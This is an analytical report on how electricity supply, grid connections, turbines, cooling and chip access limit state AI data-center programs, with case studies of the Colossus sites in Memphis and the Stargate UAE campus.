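# Electricity and data-center construction as limits on state AI programs

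## What a frontier data center needs from a power grid

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. It uses far more electricity per square meter than the older data centers that store email and serve web pages. The largest, which American companies own, now draw about as much power as a mid-sized city. Governments in the Gulf and Southeast Asia want such centers on their own soil, and governments under sanctions, such as those of Russia, Iran and North Korea, have military and political reasons to want them too.

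A shortage of electricity, power and cooling equipment (turbines, transformers, cooling units), chips, or money could stop a state AI program. In most countries, one of these will halt the program at a smaller size than the others would. Identifying which one requires knowing what a data center needs.

*IT power* is the electricity that the servers, network and storage draw. *Facility power* is the total the site takes from its supply, which is IT power plus cooling, lighting and electrical losses. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means overhead equal to 20% of IT power. A *frontier cluster* is a single site comparable with the largest in the world, which in late 2026 means about 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), of IT power.

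### Size, growth and price

The research group Epoch AI gives the most detailed public figures in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimating each site's size from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. In November 2026 the largest site was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs about 1,037 MW of IT power for the AI company Anthropic. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 946 MW. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies OpenAI, had about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

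Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could plausibly be from 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

Since mid-2024, the IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, according to Axel Campos and Ben Cottier's analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Sites now under construction suggest a somewhat slower pace. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about sixteen months. But this estimate leaves out projects that have not broken ground, and companies now go from empty land to a working site in under two years, so a larger site could still appear by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. A government that starts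 a 1 GW site today and finishes it in 2030 would have at most a quarter of the power needed for one such run.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is about $30 billion, because some of that power goes to cooling and losses instead of servers. Epoch AI applies one rate to every site, whatever the chips or the country, so it is only a rough guide for a state that has to buy through middlemen. The listed costs also exclude power plants. Still, the rate is reasonably close to a separate figure for Abilene. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) gives that site a peak load of 1.2 GW and a cost well over $40 billion, compared with $36 billion at the facility-power rate.

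### From fuel to chip

A gas-fired plant burns fuel to spin a generator. A step-up transformer raises the voltage, since lines lose less energy at high voltage, and a transmission line carries the power toward the data center. At the site's substation, other transformers lower the voltage, and circuit breakers cut the supply when something fails. Cables carry the power from there to the computer halls, with batteries and usually diesel generators as backup. In each rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, power electronics feed direct current to the chips.

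Epoch AI calculates that in a data center with Nvidia's GB200 servers at peak load, the AI chips use about 40% of the electricity that enters the site. For every 100 watts the chips use, the rest of the server (ordinary processors, memory, internal links) adds 53 watts, switches and management machines add about 21, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add about 70, for a total of about 244 watts.

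The density of this load would also matter to a state planner. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts (kW), compared with about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A government cannot simply fill an old server hall with such racks, because the wiring and cooling would be too weak.

A frontier data center's load is also unsteady, because thousands of chips compute in step, pause to exchange results, and start again. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings of more than half the rated load within a second. At a 1 GW site, that means demand drops and returns by some 500 MW, a change about as large as the sudden loss of a large generating unit. A continental grid can absorb this. On a small country's grid, it could disturb the frequency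 for everyone, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) warns of harm to hospitals and nearby homes even in the United States. On-site batteries can smooth the swings, but the state has to buy those too.

### The slowest links

A typical data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, while grid projects take about five to ten years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a paper on how data centers connect to power systems. Most of the difficulty in powering data centers comes from this mismatch.

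Where a country needs new power plants, the wait for heavy machinery determines how soon it can have them. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the wait at three to four years for both gas turbines and step-up transformers, up from about 18 months. A gas plant that once took two years to complete now takes at least four. A combined-cycle plant, which burns the least fuel because it uses its own exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, takes four to six. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and three firms (GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi) dominate the market for large turbines. A government that orders today must wait behind American buyers who ordered earlier, and all three firms may refuse to sell to a sanctioned government.

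A data center also needs a grid connection, which includes the lines, the substation and permission to draw power from the public network. The wait for one can reach seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) reports that it can reach ten years in Europe's established hubs. New power plants also have to wait, and the median time American plants spent in the connection process rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress.

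Some of the delay in connecting data centers to the grid is administrative. American grid operators study connection requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing, so developers file speculative and duplicate ones. In October 2025, data centers were requesting 143.5 GW of connections in Texas, where the grid's record demand was 85.9 GW. A government that owns its grid could clear such a queue by decree, but it would still face shortages of transformers and high-voltage breakers, which also cause delays. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the equipment will not arrive sooner.

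### Why a national surplus may not reach a site

Subtracting a country's electricity use from its installed capacity (the most its power plants could produce if all ran at full output) can give a badly misleading estimate of its spare power, as American experience shows.

Installed capacity counts a solar farm at its noon output, but a grid operator also has to meet demand on a windless winter evening. Planners therefore count only the share of each plant's capacity that they can rely on at peak demand. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 study from a Washington think tank, lists the shares used by PJM, the largest American grid operator: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. At those rates, adding 1 GW of dependable supply takes about 1.3 GW of new gas plants or 7.7 GW of new solar panels. Other grids, such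 as those with large hydroelectric dams, would have different figures. American installed capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but dependable capacity has stagnated or even shrunk.

Dependable capacity can also be in the wrong place. If the lines between a cheap power plant and a city are full, the operator has to run a more expensive plant nearby. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost American customers $11.5 billion in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that data centers along the M4 motorway in West London took up so much of the local grid's capacity that housing projects had to wait. Population growth and electrification also contributed to the delays. Britain as a whole had no shortage of electricity at the time. Amsterdam paused new data centers for a similar reason.

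A country can generate a surplus of electricity over the year and still have a *peak deficit*, meaning that demand exceeds available supply in the hour of highest demand. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the Texas grid was unused half the time, but the grid's operator forecasts a shortfall for the summer of 2028.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the American grid could find room for 76 GW of data centers if they partially shut down when the grid is most strained, giving up just 0.25% of their yearly consumption. Ostrovsky adds that if this were easy, companies would already be doing it. A government could instead keep the data centers running and cut power to other users. American utilities can do that only in emergencies. A state that treats AI as a military program could do it every summer afternoon, though this would anger households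 and idle factories. Such a state may therefore be able to power more data centers than its grid statistics suggest.

### Cooling, heat and water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the site has to remove that heat as fast as the equipment produces it. Older data centers do this with fans and air conditioners. At 100 kW per rack, air cannot carry heat away quickly enough, so AI sites use liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, then passes its heat to a separate loop of water.

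Once the heat is out of the hall, there are two common ways to remove it from the site. An evaporative system uses a chiller (in effect a large refrigerator) to move the heat into water that runs outdoors to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its refrigerator coils and evaporates almost no water, but it can use up to twice as much electricity for the same cooling.

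Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total power to the power its IT equipment uses. Google, which designs its own sites, averaged 1.09 across them in 2025. The average for data centers of 30 MW and over is 1.44, according to an Uptime Institute survey that Epoch AI cites. To estimate peak load, Epoch assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others, with a higher figure for sites that rely on air cooling. At 1 GW of IT power, a PUE of 1.4 requires 200 MW more than a PUE of 1.2.

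Hot weather raises the ratio because chillers use more electricity when the outside air is hot. In a hot country, this extra load comes on the same afternoons when air conditioning demand is high. Texas, for example, set its demand record in August. Cooling towers also lose much of their advantage in humid weather, because damp air takes up less water vapor.

Evaporative cooling works best in dry air, but dry countries tend to be short of water. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that shed 1 GW entirely this way would lose about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day at full load. At an average load of 70%, it would lose about 2.4 billion gallons a year, or about a seventh of the 17.4 billion gallons that all American data centers used directly in 2023. A large farming district uses more, but the demand would be noticeable in a desert city that relies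 on desalinated water. A government there can either pay for the water or accept air cooling and a higher PUE, and the site is feasible either way. Heat and drought matter mostly because they increase the power the site needs, by perhaps a fifth.

### A yardstick: 1.4 GW and 8.6 TWh

For comparing countries it helps to fix one site and hold it constant. Take a frontier cluster with 1 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4, a fair assumption for a builder without Google's engineers or for a hot climate:

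1 GW × 1.4 = 1.4 GW of facility power

Data centers do not run flat out all year. Their average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, Epoch AI finds, because of idle time and maintenance. At 70%, over the 8,760 hours of a year:

1.4 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8,600 gigawatt-hours, or 8.6 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The city of Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year. The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, so a data center that used as much as Seattle would add a little under 2%.

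The estimate falls to 7.4 TWh at 60% average use and rises to 9.8 TWh at 80%. It is probably slightly high, because PUE averaged over a year is lower than PUE on the hottest day.

A country needs enough dependable capacity and transmission lines to deliver the 1.4 GW to a particular substation even in the grid's worst hour. It also needs enough fuel and generation over the year to supply the 8.6 TWh. A gas plant that turns half its fuel's energy into electricity would burn roughly 1.7 billion cubic meters of gas to produce that much, which is trivial for a large gas exporter but a serious import bill for a country without gas.

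A site can also run without the grid, at least for a while, by burning gas in its own turbines, as SpaceXAI did in Memphis. Such a site has no other power plants to draw on when a turbine fails or the load jumps, and the IEA calculates that its generating capacity has to be 30 to 70% larger than its demand. The yardstick site would need 1.8 to 2.4 GW of turbines.

### What the chips do to the power bill

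The amount of computing a government gets from a gigawatt depends on whose chips it can buy. A site's computing capacity is usually measured in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Dividing the site's IT power by its H100e gives the power needed per unit of compute.

The figures below come from Epoch AI. Those for Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia where the Chinese company Huawei runs its own Ascend chips, are from *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Analysts measured Horinger largely from satellite images of its cooling equipment. The last column shows the IT power each site would need to match Colossus 2 with its current chips.

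| Site | IT power | Compute (H100e) | IT power per H100e | IT power to match Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW | 0.9 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW | 0.9 GW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW | 0.95 GW |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW | 1.4 GW |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW | 2.3 GW |

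New Carlisle has the most power of the five but only the third-most compute, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips. Horinger is the relevant case for sanctioned states. Matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency would take 1.112 million × 2.1 kW, or about 2.3 GW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, that is 3.3 GW at the substation and 20 TWh a year, compared with 1.3 GW and 8 TWh for Colossus 2 on the same assumptions.

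Estimation error cannot easily explain a gap of two and a half times. Even if the IT power figures for the two sites were each off by the full factor of 1.4, in opposite directions, Horinger would still need more power per unit of compute. Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close soon. It projects that in early 2028, with a newer Ascend chip in one more building, Horinger will have 141,000 H100e on 351 MW, or about 2.5 kW each. The comparison uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is only one way to compare chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so the gap equals a little under three years of progress. Any state using chips three years behind the best should expect to need about two and a half times as much power for the same compute.

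### Power first, or chips and money first

People who study AI infrastructure disagree about which limit matters most. Some think power and cooling are the main constraint, and that chips go wherever there is power. Others think chips and capital limit builders first, and that a builder who has both will find a way to get electricity.

A government can fly in chips, smuggle them or rent them, but a 1.4 GW power supply has to exist at the site, and money shortens the wait for it only a little. CSIS supports this with the example of American companies, which in 2025 could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, rented road-portable gas generators at a far higher unit cost rather than wait for the grid. According to CSIS, how soon a site could get power mattered more than the price of electricity, the cost of land and even access to the best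 chips. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which considers states that want their own sites, calls energy the dominant constraint because connection capacity and transformers often determine a site's size before anyone installs a server.

A site is also a heavier load on a small grid. Epoch AI calculates that the 20 to 30 GW American AI data centers may need by late 2027 is at most 5% of American generation, but 30 GW would be half of France's. One frontier cluster needs far less, and France could host several, but many countries that might want one have much weaker grids.

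Some of this evidence deserves less weight. OpenAI paid for the CSIS study, and it would benefit from faster permits because it buys power by the gigawatt. Northern Virginia has seven-year waits, but it is also where many companies want to build, because of its fiber-optic links and nearness to customers. The study notes that a training site needs neither and can go wherever power is available. A government can choose its location the same way, and could even split the work among several sites with spare power, an approach called distributed training.

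The argument that chips and capital are tighter limits than electricity begins with prices. At $0.16 per kilowatt-hour, the yardstick site's 8.6 TWh would cost about $1.4 billion a year. That is the average American household rate, well above what large industrial buyers pay. The servers and network cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year if they last five years. A builder who can afford the chips can therefore afford to pay double for electricity, and Ostrovsky concludes that those willing to pay for chips will probably manage to pay for power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also predicts that no energy bottleneck will stop American scaling before the end of the decade.

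Power is not always cheap. The newest pair of American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost $32 billion, nearly as much as a whole frontier cluster. Gas turbines are far cheaper, but buyers can't always get them.

Events in 2026 also pointed to chip supply as the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* found that the big cloud companies were ready to spend more but couldn't, because factories could not make enough advanced logic and memory. C.C. Wei runs TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's leading AI chips. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he told investors that his customers' customers had told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to last at least through the end of 2027. Only three firms make nearly all of it, according to Epoch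 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and a shortage of any one component delays the finished chip.

China comes closest to a natural experiment on whether ample electricity is enough. It has more than enough, since 30 GW would be about 2.5% of its generation. But the Horinger data center has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, and according to Epoch AI, the supply of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of that memory for 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

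For American companies, the part of this position about money is the weaker one. In an Epoch AI analysis, Campbell Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's building program that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The IEA is more cautious, noting that these investments have outgrown company balance sheets and now depend on capital markets. A government under sanctions cannot borrow in those markets, so it would have to take the $38 billion from its budget or reserves.

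Wei's remark also partly supports the other side. In his retelling, the cloud companies could tell him to ignore power because they had started working on their supply five or six years earlier. Chips limit them now because they had already arranged their power. A state that begins in 2026 has not done that work, so the American chip shortage is little evidence of which limit that state would meet first. The chip limit would also take a different form, since American buyers wait and pay high prices while sanctioned buyers are refused.

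The chips a state can get also affect how much power it needs. Matching Colossus 2 takes roughly 1.3 GW at the substation with Nvidia's best chips, but 3.3 GW with chips like Huawei's. A state limited to the latter would also need the equivalent of more than a million H100s in chips that Huawei can hardly make fast enough for China.

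## Memphis, Tennessee: the fastest large build, on gas turbines

Two data centers in Memphis are the best evidence of how quickly a builder with money and chips can get electricity. SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it in 2026, built both.

### Colossus 1: from 8 MW to about 300 MW

The first site, Colossus 1, began as an empty Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis. Phoenix LLC bought the factory for $35 million in December 2023, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter essay. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, say the build took 122 days "from scratch", although the walls and roof were already standing. The first chips were running by early September 2024, three months after the public announcement. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* reports that xAI doubled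 the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

The factory's substation could deliver 8 MW, about a twentieth of the 150 MW that xAI first requested from the grid, so the company brought its own generators. Gas engines on truck trailers began arriving in June 2024, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of on-site power by the data firm Cleanview. xAI also rented gas turbines of about 16 MW each, small enough for an ordinary truck to haul.

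Meanwhile, xAI built a new substation itself in 97 days for $24 million, according to the newsletter. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility, approved 150 MW in November 2024, two months after the cluster started. TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said the utility had a duty to serve but could set conditions. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that xAI agreed to install batteries and to cut its load within 30 minutes of a request.

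By May 2025 the site was drawing 150 MW from the grid, 8 MW through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A third substation was to bring the total to 300 MW that fall. Until then, about half of the turbines would keep running to power the second phase, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

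TVA did not approve the second 150 MW until February 2026, according to the newsletter. In August 2026 the city utility was still supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined, according to local reporting cited in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Colossus 1 has therefore probably drawn about half of its 300 MW from gas for most of its life. Ontiveros and colleagues count about 240 MW of rented turbines there, which is enough to supply that half and matches fifteen units of 16 MW.

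### Colossus 2: a power plant in the next state

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis on March 7, 2025, along with 100 acres next to it. By August 22 the site had 119 chillers, enough to cool roughly 200 MW, but no substation and no turbines.

The power came from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI had acquired a disused Duke Energy power plant. The company ran cables from there to the warehouse. Residents and officials in Tennessee had objected to more turbines, while Mississippi's regulator let the company run them for up to twelve months without an air permit. A retired gas plant is also convenient because it is likely to have a pipeline already.

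xAI again rented much of its equipment. In September 2025, Solaris Energy Infrastructure owned about 600 MW of gas turbines, and about 400 MW of them served xAI. The two companies also formed a joint venture to own another 900 MW.

The number of turbines at Southaven grew from 18 in the summer of 2025 to 57 a year later, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By July 2026, state regulators counted 69, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

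Epoch AI's November estimate of 946 MW of IT power implies 1.1 to 1.3 GW of facility power, at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The Southaven plant's capacity exceeds that load by 34 to 56%, which is within the 30 to 70% margin that the IEA calculates for a site without a grid connection.

SpaceXAI has since gone back to the grid for power. In August 2026 TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 MW for Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI agreed to build the transmission lines and transformers itself. On November 29 Musk announced a 500-kilovolt link that would supply almost a gigawatt more. Voltgrid News noted that TVA had not confirmed that figure at the time. Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site had connected.

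### How a site runs without the grid

A gas turbine compresses air and burns gas in it, and the hot exhaust spins blades that drive a generator. Utilities prefer very large turbines in combined-cycle plants, which turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity but take about two years to build after the turbine arrives. Data center builders use smaller turbines that run on their own. The table gives figures from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

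| Machine | Size of one unit | Cold start to full power | Installed cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (a jet engine bolted to the ground) | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | about 20 minutes | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Siemens Energy, Caterpillar (Solar Turbines), Everllence |
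| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | about 10 minutes | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Wärtsilä, Bergen, Jenbacher, Caterpillar |

The yardstick site would need 1.8 to 2.4 GW of such machines. At $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, they would cost $2.7 to $4.8 billion, adding 7 to 13% to the $38 billion cost of the data center.

Fuel is the larger penalty. A small turbine without a steam stage typically turns about 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity, and less when it runs below full load. At 35% efficiency, the yardstick site would burn about 2.4 billion cubic meters of gas a year, compared with 1.7 billion at 50%. American companies accept the extra fuel cost because a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10 to $12 billion a year, so every month of delay is expensive. A government that wants the site for its army or its scientists would not have that revenue to offset the gas bill, though it may value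 speed just as much.

Engines cope better with heat, dust and impure fuel, but a 2 GW plant would need at least 400 engines of 5 MW. If each needed a minor service every 2,000 hours, crews would carry out about 1,750 a year.

The site also needs batteries because, according to SemiAnalysis, the load of AI training can swing within milliseconds. Turbines cannot follow changes that fast, so batteries charge in the dips and discharge in the spikes. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, each a battery the size of a shipping container. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that by November SpaceXAI was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours at Colossus 2. That could carry a 1.3 GW load for about four and a half hours, far more than smoothing requires,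 so the company probably also wants backup for turbine failures and for hours when TVA asks it to cut back.

### The permit dispute

In 2024 xAI got permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus 1. In spring 2025 aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists treats this as a clear violation and credits public complaints for xAI's next steps. The company removed turbines, obtained a permit for 15 permanent ones in July, and had 12 in place by October. The Greater Memphis Chamber said the turbines were removed because the new substation had made them unnecessary. The photographs and the substation came within the same few weeks, so it is hard to say how much the photographs mattered.

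The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's regulator had told xAI that its turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 MW, that could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on emails between regulators and the company's consultants that put the number at 59. By autumn the alleged emissions had risen to more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The increase is roughly in line with the plant's growth.

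In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case against xAI. Mississippi Free Press quotes the department's argument that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. The court denied the request on October 19. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own motion on October 30, ruling that the turbines are not exempt "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind her.

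This ruling lets the case continue but does not shut down any turbines. The NAACP wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, a full year of fines would total about $1.2 billion, or around a tenth of what a gigawatt of computing can earn. Mississippi has upheld a permit for 41 turbines at the site with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. The company has lost money and goodwill over more than a year of litigation and noise complaints, but the dispute does not appear to have slowed the data center.

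### How unusual the speed is

Ontiveros and colleagues report that Colossus 2 installed as much cooling capacity in its first six months as Stargate Abilene did in 15. Chips start working some time after the cooling is in place, and SemiAnalysis, which published the comparison, writes somewhat admiringly about xAI. A more cautious measure is the 20 months from the warehouse purchase in March 2025 to Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW in November 2026. That is still very fast, since the Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to operation, mostly for much smaller data centers.

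The pace may be increasing. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one new building at Colossus 2 took about five months and that another, in Mississippi, should take about four. Epoch AI, by comparison, assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is finished and before any power flows. SpaceXAI now builds so quickly that it often starts a building before settling where the power will come from.

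Few other data centers have done this. Thomas found 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 GW of on-site generation, but only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026. Colossus 1 and 2 accounted for 1,498 MW of that, Abilene for 360 MW and a site in Virginia for the remaining 132 MW. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and had them running by January 2026, 13 months later.

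Governments have held up several of the delayed projects. New Mexico blocked the gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant that was to supply OpenAI and Oracle, and a 400 MW plant in New Jersey is struggling to get an air permit. A state that builds for itself could remove these obstacles, so it would probably spend less time on paperwork than American projects do. The American delays are less useful for estimating how long it would wait for machines.

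### Who makes the turbines and transformers

Small turbines arrive sooner than large ones, which take three to four years, and used or refurbished industrial turbines can arrive in under a year. But AI companies are buying these too. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reports 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect that by 2028 on-site power will supply more than half of new American data centers each year.

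The shortage has drawn in new suppliers. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility took a 1.9 GW order for xAI, and Wärtsilä, known for ship engines, has 800 MW of American data center contracts. Crusoe ordered 1.2 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Boom expects to deliver the first turbines in 2027.

New suppliers still depend on the same scarce parts. Turbine blades must survive extreme heat, so manufacturers cast them as single crystals of nickel alloy, with small amounts of metals such as rhenium and yttrium. China restricts yttrium exports. Piston engines run cooler and need much less of these alloys, so they are easier to produce in quantity.

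Large step-up transformers take as long to arrive as large turbines. The biggest makers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Korean firms such as Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric, and Chinese firms such as TBEA. An on-site plant close to the computer halls can run at lower voltages and avoid the largest units, but a high-voltage grid link needs them. SpaceXAI connected Colossus 2 little more than three months after TVA's first approval, so it must have ordered its transformers well before the approval or found some already built.

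### What another government could copy

A mid-sized state with money and no sanctions could buy most of what xAI used. Empty factories are easy to find, and any of the makers above would take its order. It could exempt the turbines from air rules by decree, which is roughly what Mississippi did. It could not easily rent the turbines, because one nearby customer was using two-thirds of Solaris's fleet in 2025. A foreign government would more likely have to order new machines and wait one to three years. It would also need a pipeline that could deliver about 2.4 billion cubic meters of gas a year, and it might lack a grid the size of TVA's to take over part of the load later. The need for equipment would delay a frontier cluster by a few years but probably not prevent it.

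A sanctioned state could match Memphis on land, labor and permits, and some have far more gas, but they would have difficulty buying the machines. Nearly all of the manufacturers above are headquartered in the United States, Europe, Japan or South Korea, and none could openly sell to a government under full sanctions. Russia builds its own turbines, and China could supply batteries, transformers and probably engines if it chose to.

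Small turbines are easier to smuggle than large ones because they can be moved on ordinary trucks. But the yardstick site would need 110 to 150 of the 16 MW units, and an order that large would be hard to hide from the few companies that make them. The buyer would also need a steady supply of replacement blades, or the plant would lose capacity every year.

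## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: ample energy, imported chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia already have much of what xAI had to improvise in Memphis. Both own large reserves of oil and gas, their governments control the companies that build power lines, and they can buy turbines and transformers on the open market. In late 2026 neither was close to running a frontier cluster, although both would be among the best-placed countries to build one if energy were the deciding factor.

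### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW campus of AI data centers on 26 square kilometers of desert. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The lead builder is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

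The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building it, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The first 200 MW should hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. IT Business Net's promotional article *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) uses an outside estimate of 140 kW per 72-chip system to calculate that these chips, in about 1,400 systems, would draw 196 MW. According to Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE*, nuclear, solar and natural gas plants will power the site.

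Published cost figures for the 1 GW cluster range from $10 billion to $37.9 billion. The lowest, from IT Business Net, probably covers only the first phase, since Epoch AI puts the cost of 200 MW alone at $7.6 billion.

According to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, said in December 2025 that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 and that more than 5,000 workers were on site. By June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the date as "before the end of this year". The third quarter passed without an opening, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected year.

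Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, lists 0 MW in operation and projects 200 MW for December. No opening had been reported by late November. The zero is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025. That image showed two partly built halls and no clear sign of others. The December projection is based on a comparison with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, and that data center is more than a year behind schedule.

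A delay of about three months is small for a project of this size, especially as a war began nearby in February, but the project is still moving more slowly than Colossus 2 in Memphis. If the first halls start in December, reaching 200 MW will have taken 18 months from the start of land clearing, while Colossus 2 reached about 946 MW in 20 months. The difference is partly because SpaceXAI began with a finished warehouse and G42 with empty desert. Epoch AI bases its projection on how fast the buildings go up and does not identify electricity as an obstacle.

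### One cluster on a Gulf grid

The yardstick site draws 1.4 GW and uses 8.6 TWh a year. IT Business Net puts the UAE's total demand in 2025 at 173 TWh. Its companion article, *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), reports that the Saudi grid delivered 160.5 TWh in the first half of 2025, an annual rate of about 321 TWh. The true Saudi total is probably higher, since the first half of the year leaves out July and August.

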